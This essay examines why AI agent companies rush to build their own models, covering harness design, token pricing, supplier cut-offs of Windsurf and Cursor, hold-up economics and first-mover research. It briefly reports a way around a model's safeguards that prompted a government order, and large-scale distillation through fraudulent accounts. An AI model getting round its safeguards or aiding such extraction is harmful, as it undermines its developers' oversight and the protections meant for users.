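# Why AI companies build their own agents in a hurry, and what the hurry does to safety

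## What an AI agent consists of and who supplies the parts

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. It is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. A company that wants to sell an agent can train its own model, which takes a great deal of money and specialised staff, or pay to use another company's, which is much cheaper at first. Many new AI companies still set out to build their own agents, and often the underlying models, and say they must do it fast. Some of their reasons are commercial, and others concern safety. Founders argue that a careful company should build agents before a careless one does, while critics answer that the race makes everyone less careful. Both arguments depend on what the parts of an agent are and who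 controls each of them.

### Model and harness

Engineers commonly describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The model takes in text or images and puts out text, but it cannot open a file or run a program. The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions and information, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and feeds back the results. The term is new, and its meaning is not settled. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some writers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool lists that exist before the model runs, and "harness" only for the software that runs it. The broader sense described above is becoming more common. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites an example from the documentation of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which describes Claude Code as the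 harness and Claude as the model inside it.

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and sort the contents into seven parts: a loop that alternates between the model and its tools, the connection to the model, the tools themselves, memory, safety controls, the coordination of several agents, and ways for users to add features. The smallest harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a single tool and covers all of these parts except coordination, which it deliberately omits, in about 100 lines of code. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, an older test made of real software faults, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different models and dates, but it suggests that most of the ability to finish a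 task comes from the model, and that most of a commercial harness is for safety, recovery from errors, cost control and convenience. Rivals also copy these features quickly. OpenAI's Codex has adopted part of Claude Code's vocabulary word for word and can import its saved sessions.

On this evidence, a company that builds only its own harness has built the cheaper part of an agent. But the harness and the model are not wholly separable. Claude Code and Codex are closely tied to their makers' models, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* points out, while other harnesses accept any model. In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), IDC expects a company that makes both to gain from fitting one to the other, in ways that separate makers will find hard to match.

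### A coding task from request to result

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) follows a small job through Codex. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the page that introduces a software project.

Codex puts this request at the end of a much longer text, called the prompt. Before the request come standing instructions for the particular model and a list of tools for running commands on the computer, keeping a plan and searching the web, plus any tools the user has added. Codex also includes the name of the current folder, any rules the user has set, and a statement of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission. It then sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs.

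The model returns some reasoning and a request, in a fixed format, to run a command that prints the README. Codex runs the command on the user's computer, adds the printed text to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. In a later round, the model outputs the command that writes the diagram into the file. A long job can take hundreds of rounds. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of another command. In Bolin's example, the user then objects that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the entire conversation as its input.

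The model selects the actions and the harness performs them, so the harness is a natural place for a check. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools that a user adds from elsewhere need their own guardrails.

The harness also keeps conversations short enough for the model, which can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation passes a certain size, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. OpenAI's servers now produce that version, and part of it is encrypted. Codex can work with any server that accepts the same message format, but its memory of a long job depends partly on the supplier.

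### How a company buys the use of a model

A harness communicates with the supplier's servers through an application programming interface, or API. Outside companies can rent access to the API, which lets them send text and get text back without ever receiving the model itself. They pay by the token, which is typically a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's new frontier model. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the same rates for the rival model. Input that the supplier has already processed in an earlier round costs far less, at $0.40 per million tokens from OpenAI and $0.20 from Anthropic.

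An agent company's costs can depend on that discount because the loop resends earlier text with every call. Suppose a job takes fifty calls to the model, the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long, and each round adds 2,000 more, of which the model wrote 500. The harness sends about 2.95 million tokens in total, nearly all of them repeats. At Astra's full rate, the input would cost $23.60. With the discount on repeats, it costs about $2. The output adds $1 either way. Switching to a different model halfway through loses the discount on everything sent so far.

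Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a customer to build Claude into its own products and sell them, and bar Anthropic from training models on the customer's data. New prices take effect no later than 30 days after Anthropic posts them. Anthropic can end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, and it can suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking certain rules. One of these rules bars the customer from using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model without express approval. Read literally, this could cover a coding agent that competes with Claude Code. Anthropic does supply such agents, so it either reads the clause more narrowly or has given its approval. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has a similar ban on using output to develop competing models, and its notice period for price changes is only 14 days. Its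 general termination clause is milder, requiring a breach or the end of the other party's business.

The ban on training competing models is aimed at distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a rival does it because the rival acquires their model's abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Most of the traffic was MiniMax's and targeted coding and tool use, the skills an agent needs. An agent company collects similar outputs in the ordinary course of business. IDC makes this point about the code editor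 Cursor, but notes that Cursor has not been accused of misuse.

### Who makes what

Model developers train general-purpose models and sell access to them, by the token to businesses and by subscription to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field, and their strongest public models in late 2026 are GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. These companies also sell their own agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so they compete with their own customers in the market for agents.

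Agent companies mainly sell agents. Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis*, an essay in a newsletter for AI engineers, explains that this is appealing because a company that replaces a measurable piece of human labour can charge by result, or $2,000 a month, compared with $20 for a chatbot subscription. A prominent example is Cognition, whose agent Devin takes a software task, works through it in an isolated environment and returns the result for review. According to figures in Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026), the company's revenue was running at $492 million a year in May 2026. By December, Cognition (2026) put it at more than $1.4 billion, and investors valued the company at $78 billion. Cursor lets programmers choose among several suppliers' models inside one editor, although it now belongs to SpaceX, which has its own model, Grok. Latent Space also lists Sierra, which sells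 customer-service agents.

Agent companies are becoming harder to distinguish from model developers. Cognition combines other companies' models with its own systems and rents a cluster of Nvidia servers for hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Exame's *Startup de IA que escreve código dobra receita em 4 meses* (2026). Cursor spent two years on its editor before it started working on models. Agent companies that take this step can start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and train it further on the work their customers do. "Building our own" can thus mean building a harness for a rented model, giving a downloaded model extra training, or training a model from scratch. These options differ enormously in cost and in how independent they make the company.

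Former staff of the large developers have founded many of the new research labs, or "neolabs". Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 such labs in two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, offers Tinker, a platform on which researchers and developers customise models. Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised a reported $8 billion for a single product that does not yet exist. At Discovery Loop, led by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, agents have run more than 5,000 automated cycles of improvement on the company's own models and infrastructure. It has 43 staff and $1.2 billion in seed funding, and has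 begun to share early results with a few companies, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. Other labs depart from the leading developers' main approach. TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) lists Periodic Labs, which is developing autonomous laboratories, and Ineffable Intelligence, whose models learn from experience more than from human text. Renting a model would not serve the purpose of most of these labs, because they are trying to invent a new kind of model.

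### Safety effort

Safety effort is the time, computing power and staff that a company spends on making a system less likely to cause harm. Before release, staff test a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving its users. Red teams attack the system to try to draw out harmful behaviour. After release, staff continue this work through monitoring and filtering. A company can also withhold a model fully or partly. In September 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale but limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

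Some safeguards have drawbacks that customers notice. Claude Fable 5.2 has filters for cybersecurity and biology, and many of the questions they flag go to a less capable model. The leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with 122 tasks, left nine tasks out of Fable's score because a fallback model was used on them, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. For businesses that require suppliers to store nothing, it is preparing a monitoring system that works on data in the customer's own storage.

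Safety work also competes with capability work inside the company for chips, skilled people and time. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work for days and to direct more than a thousand subordinate agents. Testing how it behaves over such a run means letting it run that long, on chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve paying users. The people best able to find out why a model misbehaves are often people who could be making it more capable. Anthropic released Fable models in June and at the start of September, and by mid-November a third model was on sale and OpenAI was already advertising a new model against it. At that rate, an extra month of testing takes up a third or more of the period in which a model is its maker's newest.

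Safety work does not always compete with commercial work for resources. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and companies would do some testing anyway for commercial reasons. A company that builds its agent on a rented model cannot retrain the model, so it has less to decide and puts most of its safety effort into the harness, which determines what the agent may access, when it must ask for permission, and who looks at the logs.

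### Four claims in one

"We must build our own, and quickly" combines several claims that could be true or false separately. One, about independence, is that a company cannot safely base its product on a model whose supplier sells a competing product. Recent cases in which suppliers withdrew their models from two code editors, Windsurf and Cursor, give this claim some support. Its strength depends on how many other suppliers could meet the company's needs, and on which of the three meanings of "our own" the company has in mind.

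The word "quickly" adds the claim that whoever arrives early gains an advantage that later arrivals cannot easily take away. A company could accept the case for independence but reject this claim, and so build its own model without hurrying and rent one in the meantime.

The word "we" implies a third claim. Founders who give safety as their reason argue that which company builds the most capable systems matters to the world, not just to their investors, and that their own company would be more careful. Their intentions alone can't support this claim, because it compares their company with particular rivals.

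The last claim, usually unstated, is that moving fast reduces safety only a little, or that the loss is worth accepting. Anyone who acts on the other three claims in a hurry must assume this one. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because a company that cuts a month of testing seldom announces it, and the harm that month would have prevented may never occur or may fall on somebody else.

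## The risk of depending on a supplier that also competes with you

A company is platform-dependent if its product would fail or weaken if one supplier withdrew its service, raised its price or copied the product. Shops that sell through Amazon and companies that make apps for Apple's and Google's phones face this risk. An agent company that rents its model is in much the same position, and its supplier often sells an agent too. This is the main commercial argument for a company to train its own model. The danger is real, but in the two best-known cases the trouble began with a change of owner rather than ordinary rivalry. A company can also get most of the protection for much less than a new model would cost.

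### How a supplier can hurt a customer

A supplier does the most sudden damage by withdrawing its model. The harness then has no model to choose its next action, so every job stops until the company connects another. That can be quick, but matching the old results takes longer because engineers have fitted the instructions, tool descriptions and tests to the old model's behavior. Some customers also bought the product specifically to get that model.

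A supplier can also raise its prices, or retire a cheap model and recommend a more expensive one. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and several related models, after its usual six months' notice. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists GPT-5 mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, and the recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, at $1 and $5. A company that sends a billion tokens a month and gets back 100 million would pay $1,500 a month instead of $450. The smaller GPT-6 Luna would handle the same volume for $150, if it is good enough for the work. A company that has paid to train one of the old models further on its own examples is worse off, because that version stops working on the same day.

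Another danger is that the supplier launches a competing product. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 (Techzine, *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)*, 2025), when several of its customers were selling coding tools. The supplier pays only what its model costs to run, while the customer pays the list price, so the supplier can offer a subscription that the customer could match only at a loss.

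The supplier may also learn from the customer's usage. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit it from training on customers' data, which would be the most direct way to do this. But a supplier that bills by the token can see which customers are growing fastest and guess which products are worth copying, without reading any prompts. Windsurf did not allege either practice in its public complaint against Anthropic. Suppliers worry more about distillation, in which customers train their own models on the supplier's outputs.

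### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf made a code editor with a built-in agent, and by April 2025 it had annual revenue of $100 million. In early May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. When Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models later that month, it gave Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot direct access on the first day, but not Windsurf. At the start of June, Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity Windsurf was buying for the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*.

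*Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) gives Windsurf's account, and now appears under the name of Cognition, which later bought the company. Windsurf found some capacity at other firms that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand. It stopped offering the Claude 3.x models to free and trial users unless they supplied their own API key and paid Anthropic directly. It also cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to use it. Windsurf complained that it had always been willing to pay and had kept Claude among its recommended models, and it warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. Some of its users told TechCrunch that using their own keys was more expensive and more awkward.

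The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports the reasons given by Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. The main one was the expected purchase. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partnerships. A supplier that can't serve everyone has good reason to drop a customer that is about to join its largest competitor. But these reasons don't explain why Windsurf got only a few days to prepare, when the Bloomberg report was already about a month old.

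The purchase then fell through, partly because Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* describes what followed. On 11 July, Bloomberg reported that Google would pay $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology and hire Mohan and other key staff. Three days later, Cognition announced that it had bought the rest of the company. By 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had never before let Windsurf offer directly. Anthropic's capacity is unlikely to have changed much in five days, so the timing supports Kaplan's statement that the prospective owner was the main reason. The episode lasted about six weeks and did not prevent Google's deal.

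### Cursor and the cut-off that did not happen

SpaceX and Cursor began a partnership in April 2026 under which SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it a $10 billion break-up fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX decided in June to buy Cursor and closed the deal on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor.

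OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) cites a fear that SpaceX would break OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI pointed out that Twitter had broken its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his company xAI, which develops Grok, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that the admission concerned distillation of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel only within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not supply new models in the meantime, including the forthcoming Astra.

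Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Truell also said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of user traffic. Cursor already offered models from Anthropic and Google, as well as Grok 4.5, which it had helped SpaceX's AI unit make. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor with their own API keys. IDC expected this to suit OpenAI, because a direct contract with each developer makes misuse easier to trace. IDC also thought Codex would gain from the removal of a leading alternative.

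European law offered Cursor little help. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whom a provider drops.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended access instead of cutting it off, without naming a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the product now includes the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both teams made the agreement possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according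 to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

OpenAI has not explained its change of mind any further. If it was worried in August about misuse of outputs, one would expect it to ask for better protection against misuse. The narrow cancellation window also matters, because giving notice preserved a right to cancel that OpenAI would have lost by waiting while the two sides talked. TechCrunch, as relayed by Clubic, guesses at more commercial motives. OpenAI may not have wanted to lose sales through a popular coding tool shortly before listing its shares, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. These explanations could all be true, and the public record does not show which ones are.

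### Why the owner mattered more than the product

Windsurf and Cursor had both competed with their suppliers' agents for months before anyone cut or threatened their access. Each dispute started because another model developer was buying the company or was reportedly about to. Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot all competed with Claude Code in May 2025, and all of them had Claude 4 on the day it came out. An agent company that stays independent is therefore less likely to be cut off than the headlines suggest. But its suppliers gain some influence over who can buy it, which matters because many founders and investors hope to sell one day.

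A supplier does not always cut off a customer that a rival buys. Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after it was bought by SpaceX, whose Grok competes directly with Claude. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that the company would "continue to increase compute to support Claude models in Cursor". But in January 2026 Anthropic had blocked xAI's developers from using Claude, which they had been doing through Cursor.

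IDC's explanation is that Anthropic needs SpaceX's chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. TechCrunch puts the payments at $1.25 billion a month. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth and had seen closer to eightyfold. Anthropic has not given its need for chips as the reason, but that explanation fits the facts better than a general policy against supplying rivals would. A cut-off would hurt both companies because each could retaliate, which a small agent company could not do.

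A supplier's capacity shortage can hurt customers even when they don't compete with it. In the spring of 2026, some people on Anthropic's $20 subscription lost access to Claude Code within days of signing up, and Gergely reports that Anthropic banned some corporate accounts without warning. Gergely suspects that a capacity shortage caused both, but Anthropic has confirmed only the shortage.

### A cut-off ordered by a government

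Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models*, 2026). *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

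Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. It replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its faults, that this found only minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that the same standard could halt every new release in the industry.

Agent companies that had moved their products to Fable 5 that week got almost no notice. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), Anthropic told developers that open sessions would end in an error and that API requests to the model would fail. It advised them to switch to its other models, which still worked. A British minister noted that the pause affected customers in both the UK and the US, and linked it to whether a country should control its own technology.

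Rivalry played no part in this. Training their own model would not have protected customers much, because the order applied to the developer itself, and an American company that had built an equally capable model could have received the same one. Having a second model ready helped customers, even if it was an older one from the same supplier. If an order had covered all of a company's or a country's models, they would have needed a supplier elsewhere or a model they had already downloaded.

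### Hold-up

A customer that has invested in one supplier is vulnerable to what economists call hold-up. This problem arises when a company makes an investment that is worth much more inside one business relationship than outside it. The other side can then demand better terms, because the company would waste its investment by leaving.

In a hypothetical case, an agent company spends $10 million fitting its product to one supplier's model. It expects the product to earn $30 million before model fees, which it expects to be $15 million, leaving a profit of $5 million. Refitting the product to a rival model with the same fee would cost $6 million. Once the company has fitted its product to the first model, the supplier can raise its fee by almost $6 million and still keep the customer, because switching would cost slightly more. The increase would turn the company's profit into a loss of nearly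 $1 million. A founder who foresees this might never start the company, and the supplier would then miss out on the original $15 million in fees.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) that firms respond to this danger by owning what they would otherwise buy. For an agent company, that means training a model. But the supplier in the example has power only because refitting costs $6 million. If refitting cost $500,000, the supplier could hardly raise the fee at all. For an ordinary agent, the cost may well be closer to the lower figure. TecAdmin advises developers leaving GPT-5 that changing the model's name is enough for most code, though this applies to switching between one supplier's models, and changing suppliers takes more testing. Switching costs more if the company uses a retrained version of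 the supplier's model or memory that only the supplier's servers can read. A company can avoid much of this cost by deciding early not to use such features.

Contracts also help. Cursor's negotiated agreement gave it 76 days between notice and shutoff, while Windsurf had fewer than five days to find replacement capacity. A customer can bargain for a long notice period or a price ceiling before it invests, while it can still go elsewhere, though a new company that buys little will not win many concessions.

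### When platform owners enter their customers' markets

Research on older platforms suggests what can happen when an owner starts selling what its customers sell. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, recorded more than 160,000 products that outside sellers offered on Amazon in 22 product subcategories, and checked them again ten months later. Amazon had begun to sell about 3% of them itself. It tended to choose products with higher sales and better reviews, and to avoid those whose sales took sellers more effort to grow. Shipping costs fell and demand rose for the products Amazon began selling, so shoppers gained, but the affected sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon.

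The 3% rate was harmless for most sellers, but it is less reassuring for an agent company because the products at risk were the successful ones. The finding about effort is more encouraging because tedious work specific to one kind of customer seems to give some protection.

*Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) found that Android app developers respond to competition from Google before it begins. The study compared developers who faced a growing likelihood that Google would enter their market with developers who did not. The threatened developers put less work into improving the exposed apps and raised their prices, and they did more of both once Google had entered. They moved their effort to new apps and to apps that Google was not threatening. Some of the lost work may have mattered little to users, since many of the apps already did much the same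 thing.

A platform owner's entry into a market does not always discourage the companies already there. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer and colleagues (2018) followed 6,620 Android apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015. Photography apps became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update than comparable apps in other categories, apparently because Google's entry drew users' attention to the whole category.

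The agent market only partly resembles these markets. An app maker who leaves Android loses Android's users, but an agent company that changes its model keeps its own customers, so a model supplier has less power than Google or Amazon. The supplier also has a stronger reason to enter the market, because agents use its models heavily. So far, the coding market looks more like the photography apps than like Amazon. Cursor sold for $60 billion eighteen months after Claude Code appeared, and Cognition's revenue nearly tripled between May and December 2026. Both companies succeeded, though, and those that gave up when a supplier entered their market seldom make the news.

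### Terms that close one way out

Suppliers' terms bar an agent company that fears its supplier from using the rented model to train a replacement. Anthropic bans using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's ban is narrower. It covers using outputs to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", which leaves room for a competing agent.

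The suppliers have a fair case for the rule, since a customer that copied a model would leave its developer to bear the cost of training it. Anthropic also enforces the rule technically. When it launched Fable 5, it sent questions related to distillation to a less capable model.

For the customer, though, the rule adds to the risk of hold-up. The cheapest way to replace a supplier is to train on its model's output, and a company that does so gives the supplier good grounds for ending the contract. Makers of coding agents also rely on Anthropic continuing to supply them despite its wider ban on competing products. The rules still allow training on material from other sources, such as a downloaded model, code written by the company's own engineers, and records of which changes its users kept, if those users agree.

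### Depending less without training a model from scratch

Buying from several suppliers is the simplest protection. Because Cursor did this, OpenAI's notice threatened only about a twentieth of its traffic, and Windsurf had other models to offer its users. But a harness designed for every model can't take full advantage of any one of them. IDC describes a choice between tight coupling, which gives control over cost and performance, and loose coupling, which lets users choose a model but leaves the product exposed to changes in access and price. IDC doesn't think the market has settled which is better.

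An open-weight model almost eliminates the risk of being cut off, because the company keeps a copy and can run it on any suitable chips, but the company still depends on the model remaining politically acceptable. Cursor built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In November 2026, a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives disclosed that Cursor would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Moonshot could not have taken Kimi K2.5 back, but political pressure in Washington could still make it awkward to use. The committees also found that the United States had no open model that could compete on price and performance.

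Cursor's history is the clearest example of what Latent Space calls an agent lab, a company that builds a product first and works on models later. By the time Cursor started working on models, it had revenue, millions of real coding tasks to learn from, and a good idea of which tasks a cheaper model could handle. It built Composer on a downloaded model, then worked with SpaceX's AI unit on Grok 4.5, which launched in July 2026. Starting with a model would have meant spending the money before knowing what customers wanted. But this route did not make Cursor fully independent. It got a frontier model by joining a company that had one, and that move put its supply from OpenAI in doubt.

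Some companies are content to depend on a competitor. Apple competes with Google in phones, and in January 2026 the two announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next foundation models on Gemini. Apple could afford to train its own models and had been trying to. It is also a customer Google would badly want to keep, and the models run on Apple's devices and private servers, so Google can't switch them off just by refusing API requests. A start-up that pays by the token has none of these advantages, so Apple's example is weak evidence that the start-up can safely depend on a competitor.

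Windsurf took a similar view of its business even while it was losing access to Claude. It said that building a wrapper around a model is not hard, and that its value lay in its design, its understanding of a customer's existing code and its arrangements for large companies. The Decoder reports the counterargument that none of this matters if the code is poor, and that the model determines the code's quality. Both views can be right as long as more than one good model is for sale.

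### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an agent company thinks there is a 10% chance each year that its supplier will cut it off, and that a cut-off would cost it $40 million in lost sales and hurried repairs. Its expected loss is $4 million a year. Training and maintaining its own model would cost $30 million a year, far more than the expected loss, even if the model removed the risk entirely. The yearly chance of a cut-off would have to exceed 75% (30/40) to justify training on these grounds alone.

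Savings on purchased models lower the chance of a cut-off at which training pays. Suppose the company's own model could do 60% of the work it now sends to suppliers, at half the cost. The company would then save 30% of its bill. If *S* is that saving in millions of dollars, training pays when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above (30 − *S*)/40.

| Yearly bill for purchased models | Yearly saving | Training pays if the chance of a cut-off is above |
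|---|---|---|
| Savings ignored | $0 | 75% |
| $25 million | $7.5 million | 56% |
| $50 million | $15 million | 38% |
| $87 million | $26 million | 10% |
| $100 million | $30 million | 0% |

The size of the bill matters far more than the supplier's loyalty. A company with a bill of $100 million should train its own model even if it trusts its supplier completely, while one with a bill of $25 million should do so only if it expects a cut-off more than once every two years. This may be why Cursor turned to training models only after its product had grown. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because a model that can do only 60% of the work would not prevent the whole loss.

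The case for training its own model is even weaker if the company can protect itself more cheaply. If the company spends $2 million a year keeping a second supplier's model tested and ready, and this reduces the cost of a cut-off from $40 million to $10 million, the expected loss falls from $4 million to $1 million. The company then spends $2 million to save $3 million, and training could remove only the remaining $1 million of expected loss. The risk of a cut-off could no longer justify training at any probability, because even a cut-off every year would cost less than the training.

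The result reverses if a cut-off would put the company out of business. For a company worth $1 billion, a 10% chance of that is an expected loss of $100 million, so $30 million a year would be well worth spending. A company whose product works with only one supplier's model might be in that position. Windsurf and Cursor were not, because other good models were on sale.

On these figures, the company gains nothing by finishing its model this year instead of next. If its bill is rising towards $100 million, it can keep renting until the bill reaches that amount, unless the first company to train its own model gains an advantage that later ones can't make up.

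## Whether arriving first is worth the hurry

A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from launching before rivals do. The first company to launch has the market to itself for a while, but that would hardly justify the hurry if rivals caught up within months and took its customers.

The argument for hurrying is that a company that arrives early wins customers, and with them usage data, staff and capital, and keeps these gains when rivals arrive. On this argument, even a small lead also grows until nobody can close it, because AI now helps to build AI. Founders in any new industry could make the same argument about customers and capital, but the claim about AI building AI is specific to this one. If that claim is true, a lead of a few months could settle the contest for good.

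### What an early company gains

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) collects older theories about why customers favor the first product. Buyers who know that one product works tend to prefer it to newer ones they have not tried. They may also judge later products by the standard of the first, and may stay with it if switching is difficult or expensive. Switching between coding agents looks easy, because a programmer's files stay the same whichever agent works on them. An agent that a company has connected to its records, permissions and internal procedures would be harder to replace.

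Usage data could matter more than arriving first. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed models may pull ahead of open-weight ones because their developers can train directly on user feedback. That advantage depends more on how many people use a product and what data they let the company keep than on when it launched.

Staff are easy to lose. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, went back to OpenAI about a year after the company raised $2 billion from venture capitalists, according to Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux*. Founders can now sell some of their shares early, which gives them less reason to stay.

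Capital is the most convincing of the advantages claimed for arriving first. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for more computing power. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reports that training a frontier model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars in late 2025 and could soon approach $1 billion. A company with money can also tie up scarce supplies, as Anthropic did when it rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. But the flywheel favours the company with the most revenue, which may not be the one that started first.

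### How pioneers fared in older markets

By the early 1990s, most research suggested that pioneers did better than later entrants. Studies based on PIMS, a large database of businesses, found that pioneers had an average market share of about 29% and that almost half of them led their markets. Golder and Tellis distrusted these figures because the database left out companies that had failed and let the survivors classify themselves. Some 52% of the businesses in it said they were "one of the pioneers".

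So the two researchers went back to periodicals and books written while each market was forming. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories and defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell in a category. In the 36 categories where they could measure the pioneer's later performance, 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning they no longer sold under their original brand. The average pioneer had a 10% market share, or 19% excluding the failures, and only 11% of pioneers still led. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, for example, but IBM entered in 1981 and led the market by the time of the study.

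Companies that led during a market's early growth did far better than pioneers, though they entered an average of 13 years later. Only 8% of early leaders failed, more than half still led, and their average market share was 28%. The comparison is somewhat biased in their favor, because they were selected for their sales, while pioneers were selected only for their date of entry. Still, it suggests that a company gains more from being strong when demand takes off than from being first to market.

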